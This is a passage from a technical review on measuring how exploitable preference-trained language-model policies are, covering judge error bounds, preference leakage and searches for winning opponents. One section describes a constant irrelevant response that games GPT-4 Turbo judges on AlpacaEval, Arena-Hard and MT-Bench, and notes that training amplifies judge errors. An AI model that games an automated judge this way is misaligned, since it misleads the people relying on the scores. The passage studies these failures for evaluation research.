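A method that solves the oracle's game perfectly always gives c. The judge would prefer b to c 90% of the time, and people would prefer a to c 80% of the time. The oracle, in turn, would prefer c to people's equilibrium mixture 72% of the time.

A benchmark can miss the oracle's mistake completely. With b as the reference, "always c" scores 90% under both the oracle and people, because the mistake concerns only a and c. Validating a judge on a fixed-reference benchmark can miss such mistakes too. Every comparison involves the reference model, so checking the judge's verdicts against people's doesn't test the judge on other pairs, which also affect exploitability.

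A reversal does little harm when the preference is close to even. If people preferred a to c 51% of the time and the oracle's figure were 49%, the equilibrium would still change from a mixture to "always c", but that policy's exploitability under people's preferences would be 0.01. In general, if two preference functions never differ by more than d on any pair of responses, no policy's exploitability differs by more than d between the two games. This guarantee requires a limit on the largest error over all pairs, but tests of preference models usually measure the average error.

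### From average error to exploitability

Hosseini and colleagues prove what an average error can guarantee for Best-of-Nash, their method of sampling several answers and solving the game among them. Write P* for people's preference function and P̂ for the oracle's. The theorem uses two quantities, both defined for a single prompt x:

ε² = E[ (P̂(y ≻ y' | x) − P*(y ≻ y' | x))² ], with y and y' from start(· | x)

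C = max over π of E[ π(y | x) / start(y | x) ], with y from π(· | x)

The first, ε, is the oracle's root-mean-square error on pairs of answers the starting policy writes. The second, C, or coverage, measures how far another policy can shift probability onto answers the starting policy rarely gives. The shift is largest for a policy that always gives the starting policy's least likely answer, so C equals one divided by that answer's probability. If the starting policy gives K answers with equal probability, C is K.

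If Best-of-Nash samples at least 4 · ln(2/ε) · C answers, then

Duality gap ≤ 3εC

which limits exploitability to 1.5εC. They also prove that no method that relies on the oracle can guarantee much better. For K equally likely answers and small enough ε, some true preferences leave any such method with a gap of at least εC/(2√2), or about 0.35εC.

The error grows because ε weights each pair by how often the starting policy produces it, while a trained policy and its worst opponent can both concentrate on rare answers. Suppose there are 100 equally likely answers and the oracle is wrong about a single pair. That pair makes up 2 of the 10,000 ordered draws, so an error of d on it gives an ε of d√2/100. An oracle with an ε of 0.005 could therefore be off by 0.35 on that pair, enough to report a 65% preference as 30%. If the trained policy always gives one of these two answers and its opponent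 always gives the other, the oracle's estimate of the win rate is off by the full 0.35, however accurate it is on other pairs.

The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality for the general case. Replacing the starting policy with another policy multiplies the error by at most √C. The proof does this twice, once for the trained policy and once for its opponent, so the error grows by a factor of at most C. The duality gap doubles this bound, and a small allowance for strong answers missing from the sample brings it to 3εC.

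The proof of the lower bound again reverses one preference. Suppose that, according to the oracle, y₁ beats every other answer with probability ½ + δ and all the others tie. People might really prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability ½ + 3δ, or they might prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability ½ + δ. The oracle's error on that pair is 2δ in both cases, so ε is the same. The right policy is "always y₁" in the first case and "always y₂" in the second, but the oracle's output is identical in both. The best hedge is to give y₁ half the time, which still leaves a gap of at least δ in one of the two cases, where δ equals εC/(2√2).

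With ten equally likely answers and an ε of 0.01, the theorem limits the duality gap to 0.30 if the method samples at least 212 answers. The lower bound is 0.035. With 100 equally likely answers and the same ε, the upper bound is 3, although the gap can't exceed 1. In the earlier example of a 300-token answer, C would be at least 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

The bound is more useful if both the policy and its opponents can only choose among n answers sampled from the starting policy. Such a policy gives any answer at most n times as often as the starting policy does, so by the same Cauchy-Schwarz step, the oracle's win rate between two such policies is within nε of the true one. The oracle's average accuracy is therefore less informative as n grows. If ε is 0.05, the bound is 0.2 for four samples, but for 64 samples it is above one and guarantees nothing.

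These are worst cases, but training does tend to exploit an oracle's errors. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out that optimization favours the responses a preference model overvalues, so it amplifies the model's errors instead of averaging over them. They train two language models to produce comparisons on which several preference models disagree, so that people can label them. In small experiments with a synthetic oracle, this raised the share of comparisons with both high disagreement and a reversal of the oracle's preference. However, looking for disagreement can miss mistakes that all the preference models share.

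### A constant response that beats GPT-4 Turbo

The most extreme mismatch between a judge and people comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which tested a "null model" that answers every prompt with the same irrelevant text. GPT-4 Turbo judged all three benchmarks. The last column gives the best verified scores recorded before October 2024.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model |
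|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (no opponent) | 9.55 out of 10 | 8.96 out of 10 |

Length control raised the constant response's win rate on AlpacaEval because the response is short. Zheng and colleagues tried two defences, keeping the judge's exact instructions secret and filtering out improbable text, but neither reliably stopped the constant response from winning. The 83.0% win rate applies only to the older version of Arena-Hard, because v2.0 uses different prompts, reference models and judges.

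*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* predicts, without measuring it, that human annotators would give its null model a win rate of zero. This is hard to doubt, because the null model's text ignores the question. Its exploitability under human preferences would then be one half, the maximum, even though its raw win rate under the judge is 76.9%. A high score from the judge therefore cannot by itself show that people would consider a model good.

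In the judge's own game, the constant response is a legitimate and strong move. Its exploitability there is unknown, because Zheng and colleagues tested it only against the benchmarks' reference models. But the result does reveal something about GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2's reference model, which wins only 23.1% of the time against the constant response and so has an exploitability of at least 0.269 under its own verdicts. A von Neumann winner in that game would have to win at least half the time against this text on every prompt, and a helpful answer might not be able to. An exact equilibrium under a judge like this could be a policy that nobody would want to use. (A penalty for moving away from the starting policy makes that outcome less likely, since an ordinary model almost never writes such text.)

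The result does not show that other high-scoring models exploit the judge. Tsai and colleagues reasonably treat their own model's 70.18% win rate against GPT-4-0613 as evidence of what GPT-4o prefers, not of quality in general.

### Judges and the models trained on their answers

A judge can also be biased towards ordinary models that don't try to manipulate it. AlpacaEval's leaderboard has carried a warning that GPT-4 and Claude may favour models fine-tuned on their outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions with no instruction tuning, to avoid traces of other teachers. The three teachers then judged direct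 matches between the fine-tuned students on the prompts of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives the student of teacher i, and let A(i, j) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score is

½ · [ (W(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (W(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i) ]

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate over the other judge's student, the score is 20%. The table shows averages over the two benchmarks.

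| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In an evenly matched contest, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 62%. However, all the large scores involve Gemini. Such a score shows that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but not whether one or both judges are biased. GPT-4o and Llama may also have such similar preferences that each favours the other's student as much as its own, which would produce a score near zero.

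For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the effect shrank as judge and teacher became less closely related. It was 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Training a second student on the first student's answers barely reduced the effect, and the score was still 19% to 22%.

The training method matters more for equilibrium research. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers gave the score of 23.6%, but using the teacher only to choose between the student's own answers, followed by DPO, gave 5.2%. Most methods in the published results learn from preferences in this second way, so 23.6% probably overstates the problem for them. Direct Nash Optimization falls in between. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer in 23% to 67% of the training pairs, depending on the iteration.

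Style seems to explain much of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Unlike these scores, a smaller test by Li, Sun and colleagues compared a judge with people. It checked GPT-4's verdicts against human labels on pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing that model's answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Adjusting the verdicts with a held-out set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points, but rewording the judge's prompt did not help.

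### Which models the correlations were measured on

Defenders of these benchmarks reply that the scores closely track human rankings. GPT-4 also compares well with people on individual verdicts. Zheng and colleagues cite AlpacaEval figures in which GPT-4 agrees with the majority of four annotators 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single annotator. People also disagree with each other. Feng and colleagues cite two other studies in which people agreed 66% and 63% of the time.

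A group's preference function includes the disagreements among its members, but not a judge's systematic errors. AlpacaEval reports a bias of 28.4 and a variance of 14.6 for GPT-4, compared with 0 and 34.3 for people. Adding annotators averages out the variance, but collecting more verdicts from GPT-4 doesn't reduce its bias. Even a judge that always sided with the majority would define a different game, because a response that 60% of people prefer would win every time.

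The best-known correlation, 0.98 between AlpacaEval's length-controlled scores and Chatbot Arena, comes from 38 models that Dubois and colleagues found on both leaderboards in early 2024. Li, Chiang and colleagues, who built Arena-Hard, used 20 of the top models on Chatbot Arena in April 2024. Among these, the correlation was 0.932 for Arena-Hard, 0.919 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.899 for MT-Bench. Arena-Hard still put about 19 of the 190 pairs of models in a different order from Chatbot Arena. (The 98.6% in that paper's abstract measures agreement on pairs that both rankings separate with confidence. The ordinary rank correlation in that test was 96.7%.)

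These samples contain publicly released chat models, so a high correlation across them is weak evidence that the judge would agree with people about a policy optimized against it. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.98 over 38 models, and someone adds a null model that the judge ranks first and people rank last. The correlation over all 39 would still be about 0.83. A new training method also adds only one entry, so the correlation would remain high even if the judge were badly wrong about that entry.

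AlpacaEval's history suggests that this happens with ordinary training too. Its developers originally did not control for length because people in their data had a similar bias, preferring the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4. Once model developers competed on the leaderboard, GPT-4's bias could inflate scores in ways that people probably would not have rewarded. When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, the models that lost the most places were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The raw scores were therefore probably least reliable for models trained on preferences, which include those trained with equilibrium methods.

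The correlations also apply only to the judge and reference model used to measure them. Tsai and colleagues note that the 0.98 correlation does not apply to their evaluation, which changed both. It also does not apply to Best-of-Nash's 73.5%, which is not an AlpacaEval score.

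## Tests that look for a winning opponent

A policy is at approximate equilibrium if no allowed opponent beats it by much. Testing against one benchmark opponent can refute a claim of approximate equilibrium but does little to support it, so researchers who make the claim have to search for opponents that might win. The margin by which any such opponent wins is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability under the judge they used.

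The table compares four ways of searching for a winning opponent, assuming 800 prompts and a judge that sees every pair of answers in both orders. The other sizes are only examples.

| Test | Calls to the judge | Opponents it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of 20 models | 16,800 | Any of the 20 |
| Search among 16 responses per prompt | About 205,000 | Any choice among the sampled responses |
| Trained opponent | About 66,000, plus a training run | Whatever the training reaches |
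| Equilibrium over the policy and 20 other models | 336,000 | Any of the 20, or a different one on each prompt |

### The worst result over a pool

The simplest test compares the policy with every model in an opponent pool and reports its lowest win rate. COMAL's matches against seven related models were a small test of this kind. A harder test would also include models from other families, which are less likely to share the policy's weaknesses.

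The lowest measured win rate is biased low, because it usually reflects sampling error in the opponent's favor as well as the opponent's strength. Suppose a policy's true win rate is exactly 50% against each of 20 opponents. If each measurement uses 800 prompts, with a win or loss on each, its standard error is 1.77 points. The lowest of 20 independent measurements then averages 46.7%, which suggests an exploitability of 0.033 when the true value over this pool is zero. There is also a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 ordinary 95% confidence intervals lies entirely below 50%.

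To correct this, the researchers use half the prompts to choose the worst opponent, then measure the win rate against it on the held-out half, where its luck on the first half has no effect. The table gives typical results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| True win rates | Opponent chosen and scored on all 800 prompts | Chosen on 400, scored on the other 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% against all 20 | 46.7% (43.2–50.2) | 50.0% (45.1–54.9) |
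| 42% against one, 50% against the rest | 42.0% (38.6–45.4) | 42.0% (37.2–46.8) |

In the second row, the held-out result gives a lower bound on exploitability of 0.08, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.13. This assumes that the opponent chosen using the first 400 prompts is the right one, which is true about 89% of the time. Choosing another opponent makes the test understate exploitability, so this mistake doesn't make a policy look exploitable when it isn't.

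Splitting the prompts makes the interval wider but also saves money, since only one opponent has to play the second half. The alternative is to use all 800 prompts and widen each interval to allow for 20 attempts. That gives about ±5.3 points, compared with ±4.9 for the held-out half. (In practice the bias is somewhat smaller than in this example, because all 20 measurements share the same answers from the tested policy and so tend to err in the same direction.)

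### A search on each prompt

The worst-case opponent can choose a different kind of answer for each prompt, which no single model in a pool may do well. A per-prompt search builds such an opponent from samples:

1. Sample N responses to the prompt, some from the tested policy and some from other models.
2. Have the judge compare every pair.
3. Pick the response with the highest average win rate against the tested policy's samples.
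4. Sample new answers from the tested policy, and have the judge compare the chosen response with each of them.
5. Average the results of step 4 over all prompts and subtract one half.

Step 2 takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. Running each in both orders doubles the number of calls, to 240 per prompt for 16 responses and 4,032 for 64. Finding the best reply requires only the comparisons that involve the tested policy's samples, but the full table also gives the equilibrium of the sampled game, which shows whether one response beats all the others or a policy would have to mix several. Once the comparisons are done, computing the equilibrium for 64 responses takes little time, even with the linear program that Hosseini and colleagues use for Best-of-Nash, whose running time grows as N^3.5. Their faster method replaces the linear program with repeated reweighting of the responses.

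Step 4 matters even more here than held-out prompts do for a pool. If the judge has no preference and tosses a coin for each of the 120 pairs among 16 responses, the response with the best record will win nearly 11 of its 15 comparisons on average, which gives an apparent exploitability of more than 0.2. Adding prompts does not remove this bias, because the error has the same sign on every prompt. Dropping the prompts on which the chosen response loses in step 4 would bring the bias back, so the average has to include those negative results.

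Foster (2026) used this kind of split on language models in *Do Language Models Mix?*. Six models played versions of matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. For each prompt, Foster randomly split a model's replies into two halves, used one half to choose the opponent's best action, and calculated that action's payoff against the other half. Even when the models could request random numbers, the opponent exceeded its equilibrium payoff by about 4% to 14% against four of them. Against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was not distinguishable from zero.

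The matching pennies experiment shows why a search for a winning opponent has to examine each prompt separately, although matching pennies is not a preference game. In the symmetric version, Gemma 4 reasoned before answering and played the side that wants to match. It chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. Each option was listed first in half of the prompts, so Gemma 4 chose each one 50% of the time overall, which is the equilibrium value. An opponent that noticed the pattern could have won every round.

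A per-prompt search will make almost any policy with varied answers look exploitable. With a judge that ranks answers consistently, the best of four COMAL answers gave a bound of 0.3, and the best of 16 would raise it to 0.44. The bound is correct, but it mostly measures how much the policy's answers vary in quality. It is therefore more useful for comparing policies, with the same N and a shared set of candidate responses, than as a pass-or-fail test.

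The test is fairer to methods that penalize moving away from the starting policy if all N candidates come from that policy. The opponent then gives no answer more than N times as often as the starting policy does, so its divergence from that policy is at most ln N. A policy that has solved the penalized game must therefore win at least ½ − β ln N of the time against this opponent, under the training oracle and on the training distribution of prompts. With 64 candidates and a β of 0.0025, a value from one of the INPO experiments, this minimum is about 49%, so the penalty could not explain a clearly lower win rate.

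The search covers only responses that sampling can reach. If a winning response has a probability of one in 1,000, a sample of 64 contains it about 6% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including it, the search needs about 3,000 samples, which form roughly 4.5 million pairs on a single prompt. No realistic number of samples from an ordinary model would include the constant text that beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

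### An opponent trained against the frozen policy

Training an opponent can find responses that sampling would almost never produce. Researchers freeze the tested policy and use reinforcement learning to train a second model, rewarding it whenever the judge prefers its answer to a new sample from the frozen policy. They then measure the second model's win rate against the frozen policy on held-out prompts. A run of 1,000 steps, with 32 comparisons per step and two judge calls per comparison, takes 64,000 judge calls plus the compute for training, and it has to be repeated for every policy tested.

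Game researchers have used this test for years. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained an opponent with search and reinforcement learning. In small games, their estimate of exploitability converged to the known exact value. In large games, their opponent learned to exploit even an agent based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same procedure for two-player environments. An opponent trains against a fixed policy until it stops improving, and its success rate is then the estimate.

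If the trained opponent wins on held-out prompts, the result is as good as any other lower bound. If it fails to win, the policy may have no large weakness, or the training may not have found one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that best-response agents trained against frozen versions of a Liar's Poker program earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The later versions are probably harder to exploit, but the drop could partly reflect weaknesses that had become harder for these agents to find.

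How extensively a test searches for a winning opponent can affect which policy looks less exploitable. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested its agents with a quick exploiter and with the best exploiter found for each policy. Two of the agents trained by reinforcement learning were less exploitable than an agent that imitated human play when tested with the quick exploiter, but the comparison was less clear with the best exploiters.

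Some tests with language models use social games, in which both players may gain by cooperating. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen model did badly at first and began to exploit GPT-OSS only after about 50 steps, so a run that stopped at step 40 would have suggested that GPT-OSS was robust. A model trained against GPT-5 nano also learned to exploit it. The same approach failed against agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which produced a strategy similar to tit-for-tat, and the new agent learned to cooperate instead. Cooperation doesn't help in a preference game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so that failure is little evidence of whether a policy could resist exploitation there.

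Munos and colleagues trained an opponent of this type in a preference game, as a best response to their starting policy. Of their 13 models, it had the lowest win rate against that policy, so relying on it alone would have put the policy's exploitability at 0.443 instead of 0.490. The gap is small because the starting policy was weak, but a trained opponent should still be used in addition to a pool of other opponents.

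A failed search for a winning opponent is more convincing if the same training method can find one against a policy that is known to be beatable. Researchers could test the method on an earlier checkpoint that loses to a model in the pool, for example. If it can't produce an opponent that beats that checkpoint, its failure against the final policy is very little evidence of equilibrium.

### Followers that revise an answer

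Stackelberg training produces possible opponents as a by-product. In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first and the follower sees that move before choosing its own. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, trained one small Qwen model for both roles. As leader, it answers the prompt, and as follower, it receives the prompt, the leader's answer and an instruction to improve on it.

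The leader and the follower were each compared with a model trained by Nash-MD, an equilibrium method. Under the preference model used in training, the Nash-MD model had a win rate of 72.1% against the starting model and almost exactly 50% against the leader. But it lost 59.4% of its comparisons with the follower, so its exploitability in the game without a penalty is at least 0.094. In these comparisons the follower revised the leader's drafts and never saw the Nash-MD model's answers, so it counts as an ordinary opponent whose answers are written in two drafts.

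In this case, win rates against the fixed reference correctly indicated that the Nash-MD model could be beaten. The follower beat the starting model 80.0% of the time, and subtracting log-odds predicts a win rate of 60.8% against the Nash-MD model, close to the measured 59.4%.

The follower also beat the leader's answers 60.5% of the time, but it had read those answers, so this figure is not a lower bound on the leader's exploitability. In the three-response game, a follower that sees each response and gives the one that beats it would win 86% of the time against the von Neumann winner, whose exploitability is zero. For a valid test, the follower should revise a separate draft, and the judge should compare the result with a new answer from the tested policy.

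Revision does not always make a better opponent. The Nash-MD model's own revisions beat its first answers only 49.3% of the time, so asking a model to improve an answer may not help without training. In a larger experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the follower did better than the leader under AlpacaEval's preference judge, with a length-controlled score of 44.6% compared with 35.0%. But it followed instructions less reliably. On a test of instructions that a program can check, its accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 71.7% for the leader.

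Formenti and colleagues also train a leader and a follower, with the aim of exposing a judge's mistakes. The leader learned only to avoid answers on which preference models disagree, but it beat a policy trained with Nash learning 54.9% of the time under a synthetic oracle. A model trained for another purpose can therefore be worth adding to a pool of opponents.

### An equilibrium over a set of models

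Researchers who have results for every pair in a set of models can solve the game in which each player picks a model from the set. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) does this separately for each prompt. Its method, NashEval, first estimates the preference between each pair of models, correcting for the pairs that nobody compared. It then trains a network to produce an equilibrium mixture of models for a new prompt.

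They tested it with ten language models on RouterBench, a collection of mostly factual and programming tasks. If only one model got a task right, it won the comparison. If both did, language models acting as judges decided, and if neither did, the result was a tie. They collected verdicts from three judges on all 45 pairs of models for each of 500 test prompts, 67,500 comparisons in total. A second experiment used five driving programs, with simulated judges who valued speed and safety differently. They measure exploitability as a margin between −1 and 1, so the table halves their figures to match the definition used here.

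| Method | Exploitability, language models | Win rate against NashEval | Exploitability, driving | Win rate against NashEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.190 | 50% | 0.033 | 50% |
| Model with the highest estimated average margin on each prompt | 0.198 | 49.5% | 0.050 | 49.2% |
| One equilibrium mixture for all prompts | 0.212 | 48.5% | 0.053 | 49.7% |
| Top three models of an overall ranking, equally often | 0.235 | 43.2% | 0.109 | 42.7% |

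For the language models, taking account of the prompt reduced exploitability by 0.014, and replacing the best average with an equilibrium reduced it by another 0.008. In the driving experiment, where about a third of the situations had cyclic preferences, taking account of the situation reduced exploitability by only 0.003, while computing an equilibrium reduced it by 0.017. A good average result is therefore a reasonable substitute for equilibrium for the language models but a poor one in the driving experiment.

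The driving results also show that a near-even win rate against one opponent does not imply similar exploitability. The single mixture won 49.7% of its comparisons with NashEval, but its exploitability was about 60% higher.

Ma and colleagues also plotted exploitability and average win rate for language models under different cost limits. The win rate averages over all ten models as opponents and gives no credit for ties. Between about $2 and $11 per 1,000 requests, NashEval mostly had the best results on both measures. The average and worst-case measures therefore agreed in that range, but neither used a single fixed reference.

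Even NashEval's exploitability of 0.19 is high for two reasons that have little to do with its training. The opponent in this calculation has access to the test verdicts, while NashEval has to predict them from the prompt. The calculation also uses the same verdicts to pick the opponent's best model and to score it, so some of the 0.19 may be selection bias. Testing with new answers and verdicts would show how much.

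Pooling the prompts hid most of this structure. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat each of the other nine models overall on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, and GPT-5 did the same on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. But the equilibrium mixtures for single prompts varied widely, and for some programming prompts they did not include GPT-5.

To test a newly trained policy this way, researchers would add it to the set and look for the model that does best against it on each prompt. The equilibrium mixture would be a weak opponent, since many exploitable policies can draw with it. It is more useful as a training target. Researchers can train a new model to beat the mixture, add that model to the set, solve the game again and repeat. Yu and colleagues point out that methods of this kind need a lot of computation because every round requires a new best response. But the set gains the opponents that the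 current mixture handles worst.

### What to report beside the benchmark score

A paper that claims to have trained an approximate equilibrium could support the claim by reporting:

- the exact game, including the judge, the prompts, any length control, the weight of any penalty and the opponents allowed
- whether the tested policy is the last one from training or an average over the run, since a convergence theorem may cover only the average
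- the win rate against every model in a named pool, and the result against the worst one on held-out prompts, with a confidence interval
- the result of a per-prompt search at two or more values of N, scored with new answers and new verdicts
- the win rate of a trained opponent over the course of its training, with the number of runs and the result of the same training against a policy known to be weak
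- the worst opponent's answers, and how people judge a sample of them, in case it wins by exploiting the judge
- the tested policy's answers to the benchmark prompts, so that others can add opponents later.

The pool test is the obvious test to run first, because it needs no training and the other models' answers can be reused for every new policy. It takes 16,800 calls, about ten times as many as one benchmark run on 800 prompts in both orders.
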